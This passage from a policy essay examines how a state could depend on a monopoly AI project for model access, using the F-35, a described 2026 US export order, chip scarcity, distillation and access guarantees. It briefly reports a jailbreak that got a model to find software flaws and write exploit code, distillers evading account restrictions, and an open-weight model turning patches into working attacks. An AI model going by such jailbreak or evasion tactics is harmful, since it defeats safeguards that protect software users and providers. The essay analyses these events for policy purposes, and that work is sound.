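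Anthropic and its partners also chose which software to examine. Ruritania benefits when it uses the same programs as everyone else. One of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, for example, was in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their data. But nobody would have scanned the tax software that Ruritania's own programmers wrote. Shared fixes reduce the harm from being left out, but they do not let a government check its own systems. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a fear that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for cybersecurity.

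A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, work out the flaw and attack computers that still have it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, mainly to protect people who are slow to update. This doesn't hide the corrected code, which Mozilla publishes.

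On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly 1,000 dollars and needed only one click from the victim. Sharing a software fix can therefore spread dangerous capability for a time, even though the fix contains no AI. The danger lasts longest in offices with old computers and too few technicians. Withholding the fix would be worse, since the flaw would remain for anyone else to find. It would be better to deliver fixes to users sooner after publishing them. The attacks also required a capable model outside the developer's control. A monopoly that kept such models out of circulation could share its fixes more safely, although skilled people could still use them to work out how to attack computers that hadn't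 been updated.

### A finished good that needs its seller

Allied countries buy the F-35, an American fighter aircraft, as a finished product, but they still rely on the United States for software, spare parts and repairs. In terms of dependence, the F-35 is therefore closer to a recurring service than to a one-off output.

Britain saw the problem early, and in March 2006 its defence procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told the US Congress that Britain would join the next phase of the programme only if it got the technology to upgrade and operate the aircraft "without recourse to others". FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported that Australia made a similar demand. The dispute was mainly about source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers edit to change software. According to AFP's *Bush Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter*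 (2006), Britain had been preparing to abandon a planned purchase of 150 aircraft.

In May the two governments announced a settlement. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Bush and Prime Minister Blair* (2006) promised that Britain could operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft and would keep "operational sovereignty" over it. The statement did not mention source code, but Moore, Young and colleagues (2010) say in *U.S. Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* that Britain gained access to the code that year. They also report that in November 2009 the Pentagon announced that it would release the code to nobody, and that an American facility would develop the software and distribute upgrades. Britain replied that it expected to keep receiving the data it needed.

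Britain had contributed 2 billion dollars to the Joint Strike Fighter's development and was the only top-tier partner. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) reported that Britain was unlikely to leave because it had already committed so much money and political capital. Britain worried about being unable to manage without its supplier, but the United States worried about where the aircraft's code would end up and refused to share it. An observer quoted in the article explained the refusal by saying that Americans did not know which other foreigners might be working for the British.

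Those worries returned in March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence support to Ukraine. European newspapers asked whether the F-35 had a hidden "kill switch". Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that this was possible, the Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its aircraft remotely, and the Pentagon said there was no kill switch. No evidence has emerged that they were wrong. But an analyst quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) said that without American maintenance, parts and computer networks, foreign F-35s would soon be hobbled. They could still fly for a while, but without software updates they would be much more likely to be shot down by enemy air defences.

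*You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025) explains why countries that buy the jet depend on the United States. Before a mission, crews load a file describing enemy air defences, and producing these files requires facilities in the United States. The partner countries pay the full cost of the unit that programs and tests their files, yet American policy forbids them to run independent tests elsewhere. Many electronic parts are sealed, and their owners have to send them back to approved sites for repair. One British defence analyst estimated that Britain would need a decade to build a credible alternative force, which makes *m* about 120 months in the formula for the cost of a cutoff.

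A supplier can cut off a buyer entirely. In 2019, after Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles, the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme and blocked delivery of aircraft Turkey had already paid for. Supply can also fall short without a dispute. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* that the share of F-35s able to perform all their missions fell to 25% in fiscal 2025. Trevithick and Rogoway name missing spare parts as a common cause of the aircraft's poor availability over the years.

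Canada and Portugal said in 2025 that they were reconsidering their choice of fighter. Canada had planned to buy nearly 90 F-35s but was under contract for only the first 16. *European NATO nations reduce reliance on US arms imports* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reported that European governments were spending more of their defence money in South Korea, France and Israel, though many things besides the F-35 could explain the shift.

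An AI project's goods could create the same kind of dependence. If it sold a Ruritanian hospital a scanner whose software needed regular updates, the hospital would own the machine but rely on the project to keep it accurate. A buyer can sometimes negotiate better terms. As of 2025, Israel was the only F-35 operator that had won the right to fly the jet outside the American logistics network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance itself, though it still needed spare parts from abroad.

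## Sharing metered access to models, and how access has been cut off

Metered access is the easiest way to share a general-purpose frontier model, because Ruritania would need no AI chips or AI engineers. It is also the easiest to take back, because Ruritania would have only an account on the project's machines, whereas a country that buys an F-35 at least has the aircraft.

### How a provider controls access

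Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text typically a little shorter than a word. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the company's prices for three models. The strongest, Sol, costs 5 dollars per million tokens that the customer sends and 30 dollars per million that the model returns. The cheapest, Luna, costs 1 dollar and 6 dollars respectively. If a Ruritanian doctor sent Sol 2,000 tokens of patient notes and got a 1,000-token answer, the ministry would pay 1 cent for the notes and 3 cents for the answer. A million such questions a month would cost 40,000 dollars.

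Price is only one of the provider's levers.

| Lever | What the provider decides | What could happen to Ruritania |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Who may open an account and keep it | The project closes the health ministry's account |
| Location | Which countries' internet addresses can connect | Every request from Ruritania fails |
| Nationality or ownership | Which people and companies may use the model, wherever they are | A Ruritanian-owned company in Paris loses access |
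| Rate limits | How much a customer can use in a given time | Hospitals reach their limit during an epidemic |
| Price | The charge for each token | The ministry can afford half as many questions as last year |
| Filters | Which requests the model will answer | The model refuses to help a laboratory study a virus |
| Retirement | How long an older model stays available | Hospital software built around that model has to be tested again |

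A provider could make the service useless without closing any accounts by setting a very low usage limit or a very high price. Retiring a model is the least abrupt way to cut off access, because developers usually give notice and offer a newer model. But the newer model may answer differently, and a hospital that had spent a year checking the old one could not keep using it.

Filters also require the provider to look at what its customers are doing. OpenAI runs separate programs, called classifiers, that check each GPT-5.6 answer as the model writes it. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk area, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Flagged activity can lead to a review of the customer's other conversations. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models, for 30 days so that it can investigate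 misuse. If Ruritania's government used such a service to look for flaws in its tax software, a foreign company would have a record of the flaws.

### Why developers and governments like this control

Shevlane (2022) named the approach "structured access". He argued that AI software is both information that a developer can publish or withhold and a tool that people can use at arm's length. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter account by Shevlane, uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as the example. OpenAI kept the model on its own machines and let outside researchers and companies send it inputs. It banned some uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could watch for violations and cut off violators.

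By the time people understand a technology's effects, it may be too late to reverse them, a problem Shevlane calls the Collingridge dilemma. The safety case for sharing only metered access is that outsiders can study the model and find its faults while the developer can still restrict or withdraw it.

Developers also have commercial reasons to favor structured access. Shevlane notes that companies may keep models private to stay ahead of competitors. Keeping the model also lets a company charge for every use. Governments benefit because they can order one company to change a setting instead of searching for copies around the world.

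However, a provider can use the same settings for any purpose, so one that can cut off a poisoner can also cut off a hospital over a dispute with the hospital's government. Shevlane observed that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and suggested giving such decisions to a neutral third party, which government regulation might later follow. Regulation would help users if the government's interests matched theirs. Foreign users found out in June 2026 that they have less reason to expect this.

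### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join the roughly 50 partners already using Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements before they could use the model. Anthropic chose organisations whose code was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

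The Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries gaining access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency would join them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that Anthropic declined to name the other new participants. Ruritania's health ministry, which serves thirty million people, would probably have ranked low on a list that prioritized the most widely used code.

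On 9 June Anthropic released two newer versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the company received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

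The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

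Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that a hostile country's military intelligence might use, but it did not explain what danger he had in mind. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

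The government had a reasonable argument for acting before investigating. Anthropic itself had described Mythos 5 as better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The public version differed only in its safeguards, so a broad jailbreak could have given spies or criminals those skills within hours.

Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow. When it tested other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic argued that no safeguard was perfect and that if governments recalled models over findings like this one, developers could not release any new model. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

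If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what people could already do. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether the worrying capability was unique to these models or also present in unrestricted models, including open-weight ones. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before ordering it to act.

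The legal basis was also new. For years, the department had said in published opinions that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no code or technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that a bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it did not yet have that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A foreign government that studied American law in May could reasonably have concluded that its access was safe from export controls, and would still have lost it in June.

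### How the government lifted the order

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let some trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still working with officials to extend Mythos 5 to more of its Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

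Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful when customers regained access than before they lost it.

Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw the letter that ended the controls. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic publicly promised further help, including early access for government testers and significant computing power for their research. It described these promises as partly continuing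 its earlier work with the government.

Supporters of structured access can fairly count the episode as a success. After someone reported a weakness, Anthropic withdrew the model within hours, and it came back once engineers had fixed the problem. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the model if it had published the weights. But users in cities such as Ottawa and Tokyo went 19 days without it, for reasons that officials had not made public.

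### Orders, requests and company rules

On 26 June, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI said the government had requested the limit, and it objected to making such limits routine because they would keep the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. After more testing, it released the model to the public on 9 July.

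It is unclear who made this decision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official denied this and said that release decisions belonged entirely to companies. The official cited an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing and ruled out compulsory licences for releasing models. But OpenAI received the request while Anthropic was under an export order backed by criminal penalties, so the company might reasonably have treated it as more than a request.

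Companies have also blocked countries without any public order to do so. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries where it did not officially offer service, including China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to cover ownership as well as location, so a company more than half owned by Chinese firms could not use its models wherever it was based. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as the reason for prohibiting use in China.

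The first of these rules depends on a user's location, which the user can change by travelling or hide by disguising an internet address. The second depends on who owns the company, which is harder to change. Neither rule would have been enough to comply with the Commerce Department's order in June, because the order depended on each user's nationality, which an internet address and a credit card do not show.

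A customer cut off by a company may be able to switch to a rival, since the company gives up revenue by blocking a country and its competitors may take the business. Switching is harder when a state makes the decision, because it can bind every company in its territory at once. Between 26 and 30 June, foreign customers could use neither Fable 5 nor, with few if any exceptions, GPT-5.6. Contracts with both companies would probably not have given a foreign hospital access to either model, because both companies answered to the same government.

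If a government ran a monopoly project, one body would make both kinds of decision. Customers who lost access would have no rival to switch to, and no company would publicly call the order disproportionate.

### What the cutoffs prove

The June order showed that metered access can be revoked at a few hours' notice, even for allies and paying customers, but it did not show that the United States would use access to coerce other states. The government asked nothing of Canada, Japan or Germany in return for restoring the models and, as far as the public record shows, bargained only with Anthropic.

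Some people suspected other motives. Thomas and colleagues recall that the Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. No evidence has emerged that this dispute motivated the order. Even if it did, the order would have targeted an American company and affected foreign users only incidentally.

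*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) nevertheless takes the episode as a reminder that much of the world depends on the whims of one government for frontier AI. The June cutoff is good evidence of that dependence, even without coercion. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European frustration in early July that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models best at finding software flaws.

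June's cutoff is weak evidence of how painful a complete one would be, because it was quickly reversed and most customers lost little while Anthropic's older models kept working. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ruritania's hospitals got benefits worth 10 a month from Fable 5 and 9 a month from the older model, and spent 1 on switching. In a cutoff of 0.6 months, they would have lost (10 − 9) × 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. Now suppose a monopoly project had withdrawn all its models, leaving the hospitals with a fallback worth 3 a month. If they had needed a year to replace the supply and spent 5 on switching, they would have lost (10 − 3) × 12 + 5 = 89.

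American users lost access too, which makes it less likely that the order was aimed at foreign economies. This also meant the order hurt the country that issued it. Businesses and members of Congress had reason to complain, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A government should be slower to order a cutoff if it knows its own voters will be hurt.

But this protection depended partly on a technical limitation. The government had ordered a block on foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. When Mythos 5 came back, American organisations got it first. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. If they build such controls, a later order could shut out foreigners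 alone and do much less harm to Americans.

A project that served governments would find this even easier. It is difficult to identify every user from one country among hundreds of millions of private users, but an account for that country's health ministry would be registered in the ministry's name.

### Scarce chips

Ruritania could also lose access because someone else wanted the same computing time. In *Cut Off*, written in May 2026, before the order, Leicht argued that providing frontier AI is a zero-sum game. An AI company has to use chips for every answer, and the leading developers keep running short of them. Leicht wrote that technology industry veterans and Europeans who want more technological sovereignty both like to compare AI with software licences, which created some dependence but which sellers were still eager to supply to everyone. A software company wants every customer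 it can get because supplying one more office costs it almost nothing.

Suppose the project's machines can process 100 billion tokens a day, while companies at home want 80 billion and foreign customers want 40 billion. Demand then exceeds capacity by 20 billion tokens a day. Every token the project promises to Ruritania is one it can't sell to a company at home, which has votes and lobbyists on its side. Ruritania's willingness to pay therefore gives it much less bargaining power than it would if it were buying ordinary software.

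Leicht accepts that any given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper, but he says that the best models available at each moment have become more expensive to use. OpenAI's June prices fit the first claim, since its middle model, Terra, roughly matched the previous flagship at half the price. Whether Ruritania needs the newest model depends on the task. Last year's model may be fine for summarising patients' records, but a bank needs this year's model to defend itself against attackers who have it.

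AI companies appeared to ration access that summer. When Fable 5 returned, many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and after that had to pay for it with separate credits. OpenAI at first offered a much faster version of Sol only to selected customers while it expanded capacity.

Leicht expects governments to join in. American politicians had already discussed giving domestic buyers first refusal on American chips, and he thinks they could do the same with tokens. He imagines security agencies getting a new model first, followed by trusted defenders and then companies that pass strict checks, with everyone else getting limited products some months later. He is also sure that a US administration would eventually use its control over access to win unrelated disputes, since it already links trade, technology and intelligence in its negotiations.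 The June order and the limits on GPT-5.6 support much of his forecast about security restrictions, but not yet his forecast about leverage.

"Zero-sum" is too strong a description beyond the short run, because total computing capacity grows as companies build data centres. Leicht recommends building more of them, and also suggests that foreign countries host them in exchange for guaranteed access. Scarcity also raises prices, which rich countries can afford. Poorer excluded states would be shut out, even though no one had decided to cut them off.

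A monopoly could either increase or reduce other states' access. With no rival to compete against, the project could use fewer of its chips for training the next model and more for answering questions. But it could also decide that its own research was worth more than answering Ruritania's questions, and Ruritania could not buy comparable access from anyone else.

### How capability leaks out through answers

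Metered access also lets customers copy some of a model's capability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. They don't need to break into the provider's systems, because they pay for each answer, and any single question may look ordinary.

In February 2026 three American developers reported that others were distilling their models on a large scale, meaning that they were using the models' outputs to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers, with over 150,000 from DeepSeek, 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and 13 million from MiniMax. Most were aimed at its models' strongest skills, such as programming and using software tools. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs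 on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises the other two reports. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its restrictions, and Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models.

Anthropic did not sell its models in China, so these customers came through resellers that ran large numbers of accounts and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. The reported totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might make in a few weeks. A limit on each account therefore does little to stop distillation. The provider has to notice that thousands of apparently separate customers are asking similar things, and when it closes some accounts, others replace them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly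 half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The number of exchanges shows how much was taken, but not how much the takers gained from it. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure that gain, which also depends on how well a developer can use the data. The developers reporting the problem compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its figures to argue for chip export restrictions, which it already supported. Still, Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers, and three companies' reports of the same pattern are reasonably strong evidence that distillation was widespread.

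Distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's answers, weakens the safety case for structured access. A provider can switch off its own model but not the student, which may lack the original's safeguards. If the student's developer publishes the weights, anyone can download abilities that the provider meant to ration.

The same leak can help an excluded state, because the student model may be a better fallback than anything the state could build alone. Whether this would continue under a monopoly depends mainly on chips, since training a student requires both chips and a base model. A project that controlled the chip supply could limit distillation far better than the American companies did in 2026.

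The project would probably also watch its customers more closely. Leicht expects distillation to bring stricter identity checks and tighter limits for everyone. Anthropic has already strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. A Ruritanian university that asked thousands of similar questions for a medical study might look much like a distiller, and would then have to convince the project otherwise.

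## Whether a promise of access can be made hard to break

If Ruritania built its hospitals around the project's models, it would want assurance that the supply would continue. A promise is more reliable if breaking it would be illegal, physically difficult or expensive. But a safeguard that binds only the company can fail. In June 2026 Anthropic's government ordered it to cut off its foreign customers, though the company did not want to.

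### Contracts, laws and treaties

A contract can oblige a company to keep an account open, give notice before it retires a model, or pay compensation, but it cannot oblige the company to disobey its own government. Chavez (2026) writes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that an American sanctions order overrides any contract to the contrary. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email account. Taylor points out in *What happens if America shuts off your AI* that Britain lost access to Anthropic's best models in June, even though it had signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

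The government continued to influence access after the order ended. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the partners who would use their restricted cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary. If the report is right, even a company that wanted to include Ruritania could not promise to do so.

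Cloud companies have tried to strengthen their promises. Microsoft has pledged to challenge any order to suspend its European services and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop serving them. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cutoff and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent one.

Only a government can promise not to use its own powers. The Trump administration has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad". But the promise is not a law, and a later administration could drop it. Chavez proposes rules that Congress would eventually turn into law. Under these rules, the government could cut off a trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as stealing model weights or passing technology to banned users. It would normally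 have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, choose the narrowest restriction that would work, and keep essential services such as health care running.

Those rules allow for emergencies, so the government could still have acted quickly in June, but it would have had to justify excluding every foreigner. The rules would protect only allies and trusted partners, so Ruritania would first have to become one. A treaty with similar terms would be more embarrassing to break, but a state can withdraw from a treaty, just as Congress can repeal a law.

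The United States once made a promise of this kind harder to break by giving up the means of breaking it. It used to deliberately degrade the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability. An AI provider could hardly do the same, because it relies every day on being able to refuse service to criminals and to customers who don't pay.

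### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht's preferred solution, compute-for-access, would make the promise expensive to break. A country offers an AI company a site and cheap electricity for a data centre. In return, the company guarantees that customers there will get the same models as customers on the American market. If the company breaks its word, Leicht argues, it will be stuck with a costly data centre that has no power. If the US government tries to restrict access, the company will have a reason to lobby against the restriction.

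AI companies are short of computing capacity, so a country that can build data centres quickly has something to trade. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht suggested that an offer of a gigawatt within one to two years could probably secure such a deal. A gigawatt is roughly the power a medium-sized city uses. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about 540 million dollars over its lifetime, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. It puts the time from approval to first operation at about 24 months in the United States and two to three years in most of the countries studied. To deliver within one to two years, Ruritania would therefore have to build faster than most of those countries.

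Nobody has yet tested the idea. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) says the Emirates gained access to advanced models by joining an American data centre programme, but Leicht thinks they were in no position to ask for much beyond the chips. According to Leicht, American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain, and OpenAI went back on its plans for a British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A company that leaves before it has installed any chips loses little, so most of a host's leverage comes after construction.

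Leicht wants the guarantee to cover models on the open market. For restricted models such as Mythos, he thinks a country would also have to meet American security standards, including standards on its companies' ties to China. His interviewer mentioned a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials alleged had ties to China.

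Leicht also argued that the June shutdown did not violate equal access, because Americans lost Fable 5 as well. But the order applied only to foreigners, so a provider that could identify them would have broken the guarantee by obeying it.

### What each side would lose

Suppose Ruritania hosts a gigawatt of the provider's machines. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes loans of roughly 35 billion dollars to buy more than a gigawatt of chips for Anthropic, and 15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, or about 10.6 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, the provider would have about 45 billion dollars' worth of equipment and buildings in Ruritania. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of recent Nvidia chips earn nearly 200 million dollars a month at full capacity, so a gigawatt would earn nearly 2 billion a month.

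The figures for Ruritania are invented. It gets 1 billion dollars of value a month from the models and could get 700 million from its fallback. Switching would cost 500 million, and Ruritania would need a year to replace the supply. The provider pays Ruritania 50 million a month for electricity and in taxes. The provider then closes Ruritania's accounts, and Ruritania responds by cutting off the data centre's power.

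| Loss, in billions of dollars | After one month | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ruritania: switching to the fallback | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruritania: worse service | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Ruritania: lost electricity sales and taxes | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| **Ruritania in total** | **0.85** | **4.7** |
| Provider: lost sales | 2 | 24 |
| Provider: saving on electricity and taxes | −0.05 | −0.6 |
| **Provider in total** | **1.95** | **23.4** |

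The provider loses about five times as much as Ruritania over the year. Ruritania's threat is also believable, because once it has lost access, cutting the power costs it only another 0.05 billion a month. Ruritania can restore the power as soon as the provider restores the accounts.

The provider's loss could be much smaller. If it had an empty building with power ready elsewhere, and Ruritania let the chips leave, the provider might have them running again in three months and lose about 6 billion. Ruritania could refuse to release the chips, but this would amount to seizing foreign property and would deter other investors. Investors who foresaw the danger would demand better terms before building anything.

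How well a compute-for-access deal prevents a cutoff depends as much on who would bear the loss as on its size. If the US government ordered the cutoff, the company would lose the 23.4 billion, while the government would lose some tax revenue and face objections from lobbyists. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to oppose the June order and still had to comply within hours. Such a deal therefore binds the company fairly well but its government only indirectly.

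A monopoly project run by a government would bear the loss itself, so the threat would reach the people who made the decision. But it would have no private company to lobby on Ruritania's behalf, and the loss might be too small to matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If one project ran them all, Ruritania could switch off 1% of the project's capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's supply could do real harm, and compare it to the oil exporters in OPEC. Leicht is more sceptical of that comparison in an earlier essay, *Datacenter Delusions*. Ruritania would do better to act with other hosts.

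### Encrypted models on local machines

The provider could also install a model on machines in Ruritania and encrypt the weights, so that Ruritania could use the model but not copy it. In confidential computing, a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Chavez discusses this technique as a way to protect customers' data, and thinks it is becoming practical for running models but is not yet a complete solution.

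Ruritania's protection depends on who controls the decryption key. If the machines need a new key from the provider every week, the provider can stop the model by withholding the key, and an order like the one in June would force it to do so. If the machines hold a permanent key and have no outside connection, the model will keep running after a cutoff. Ruritania would lose nothing at first, because its fallback would be the same model it had been using.

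Ruritania would still fall behind. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* notes that the hosted systems companies sell as "sovereign" need maintenance and new models, and a government could forbid both. Local hosting with a permanent key therefore turns a sudden cutoff into a gradual one, which gives Ruritania time to find a replacement. It restrains both the company and its government, but only over the model already installed.

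The provider would have good reasons to refuse a permanent key. It could no longer withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, and being able to do so was the main safety argument for metered access. It would also leave its weights in a building it did not control. Leicht warns that many countries have not begun to think about securing data centres, and someone with physical possession of the machines has unlimited time to attack the encryption.

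### Shares, supplies and second suppliers

Forethought suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. A company that needs money to build data centres might agree, but the guarantee would again be a contract with a company. The investment could also give the United States leverage over the investing states, because American sanctions can make it unlawful for a company to do business with a foreign shareholder. A government-owned monopoly project might have no shares to sell.

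A country also has leverage over the government if it controls something that all AI development needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies other chip-making equipment, South Korea makes much of the specialised memory, and Taiwan's TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker. These countries could offer a steady supply in exchange for access to models, and threaten to reduce it if access stopped. Winter-Levy considers such chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI poses the greatest risks to middle powers.

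The threat would have mattered in June because the US government wants American companies to have chips, whatever it thinks of any one company. But carrying it out would have a slow effect. If ASML stopped deliveries, existing data centres would keep running, and the shortage would appear only as chipmakers failed to expand. Governments would also have to restrain their own companies, which would lose sales. The United States could retaliate in other areas, and Leicht mentions tariffs and the intelligence that Europe relies on over Ukraine.

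Few countries have such a chokepoint, and building one takes decades. TSMC, for example, has operated since 1987. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two specialities in which they are already strong, and to block foreign takeovers of important companies. Ruritania has no such speciality, so it would have to join a coalition with countries that have one. Its partners might then accept a separate deal that leaves it out.

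A second supplier helps protect a country without any promise from the first. Chatham House recommends that governments buy systems that work with several providers' models, set money aside, and negotiate an alternative partnership before they need it. In the formula for the cost of a cutoff, these steps raise *f* and shorten *m*. They help whether the company or its government cuts off access, provided the second supplier is in another jurisdiction. The June restrictions also applied to OpenAI's newest model.

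Forethought thinks China is the only realistic alternative to the United States for frontier AI. It also thinks middle powers should be willing to turn to China, and ultimately to sell it chips and chip-making equipment. The threat might work because the United States fears this outcome. But carrying it out would help a rival catch up and could intensify the race that a single project is supposed to prevent. Chatham House warns that a country dealing with several powers may make all of them suspicious. Under a complete monopoly, Ruritania could arrange only a weaker alternative.

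### Switches in partners' hands

Partners could also hold a switch that stops the project's data centres. The idea comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Each country would need a way to punish the other for cheating. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the United States would build new data centres in Mongolia and China would build them in Canada. Either country could then destroy the other's machines without bloodshed or an attack on the other's territory.

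Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a gentler version, in which American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working. If China detected a breach, it would stop sending them.

In Forethought's version of the idea, which applies to access, the United States would give its allies switches that they could use to destroy the machines in its data centres if it withdrew the models. Such a switch would bind the government as well as the company, because changing the law would not undo the damage. It would also protect a country with nothing else to bargain with, if that country could get a switch.

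The project would have to agree to all this while it still needed its partners, and chipmakers would have to build the locks. Partners would also need to know that the project had no hidden data centres. Kokotajlo's summary estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. But *5 Plan A scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that chips with such locks do not exist yet and that someone who physically has a chip might disable its controls. Detecting that kind of tampering on the other side of the world is harder than bombing a data centre.

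Mutual threats can also make conflict more likely. Forethought lists a greater risk of war among the disadvantages of a world with several strong powers. A partner could use its switch to extort concessions on fishing rights or tariffs, and a hacker or a software fault could trigger it. The project might try to disable the switch secretly, and a partner that suspected this would have a reason to use it first.

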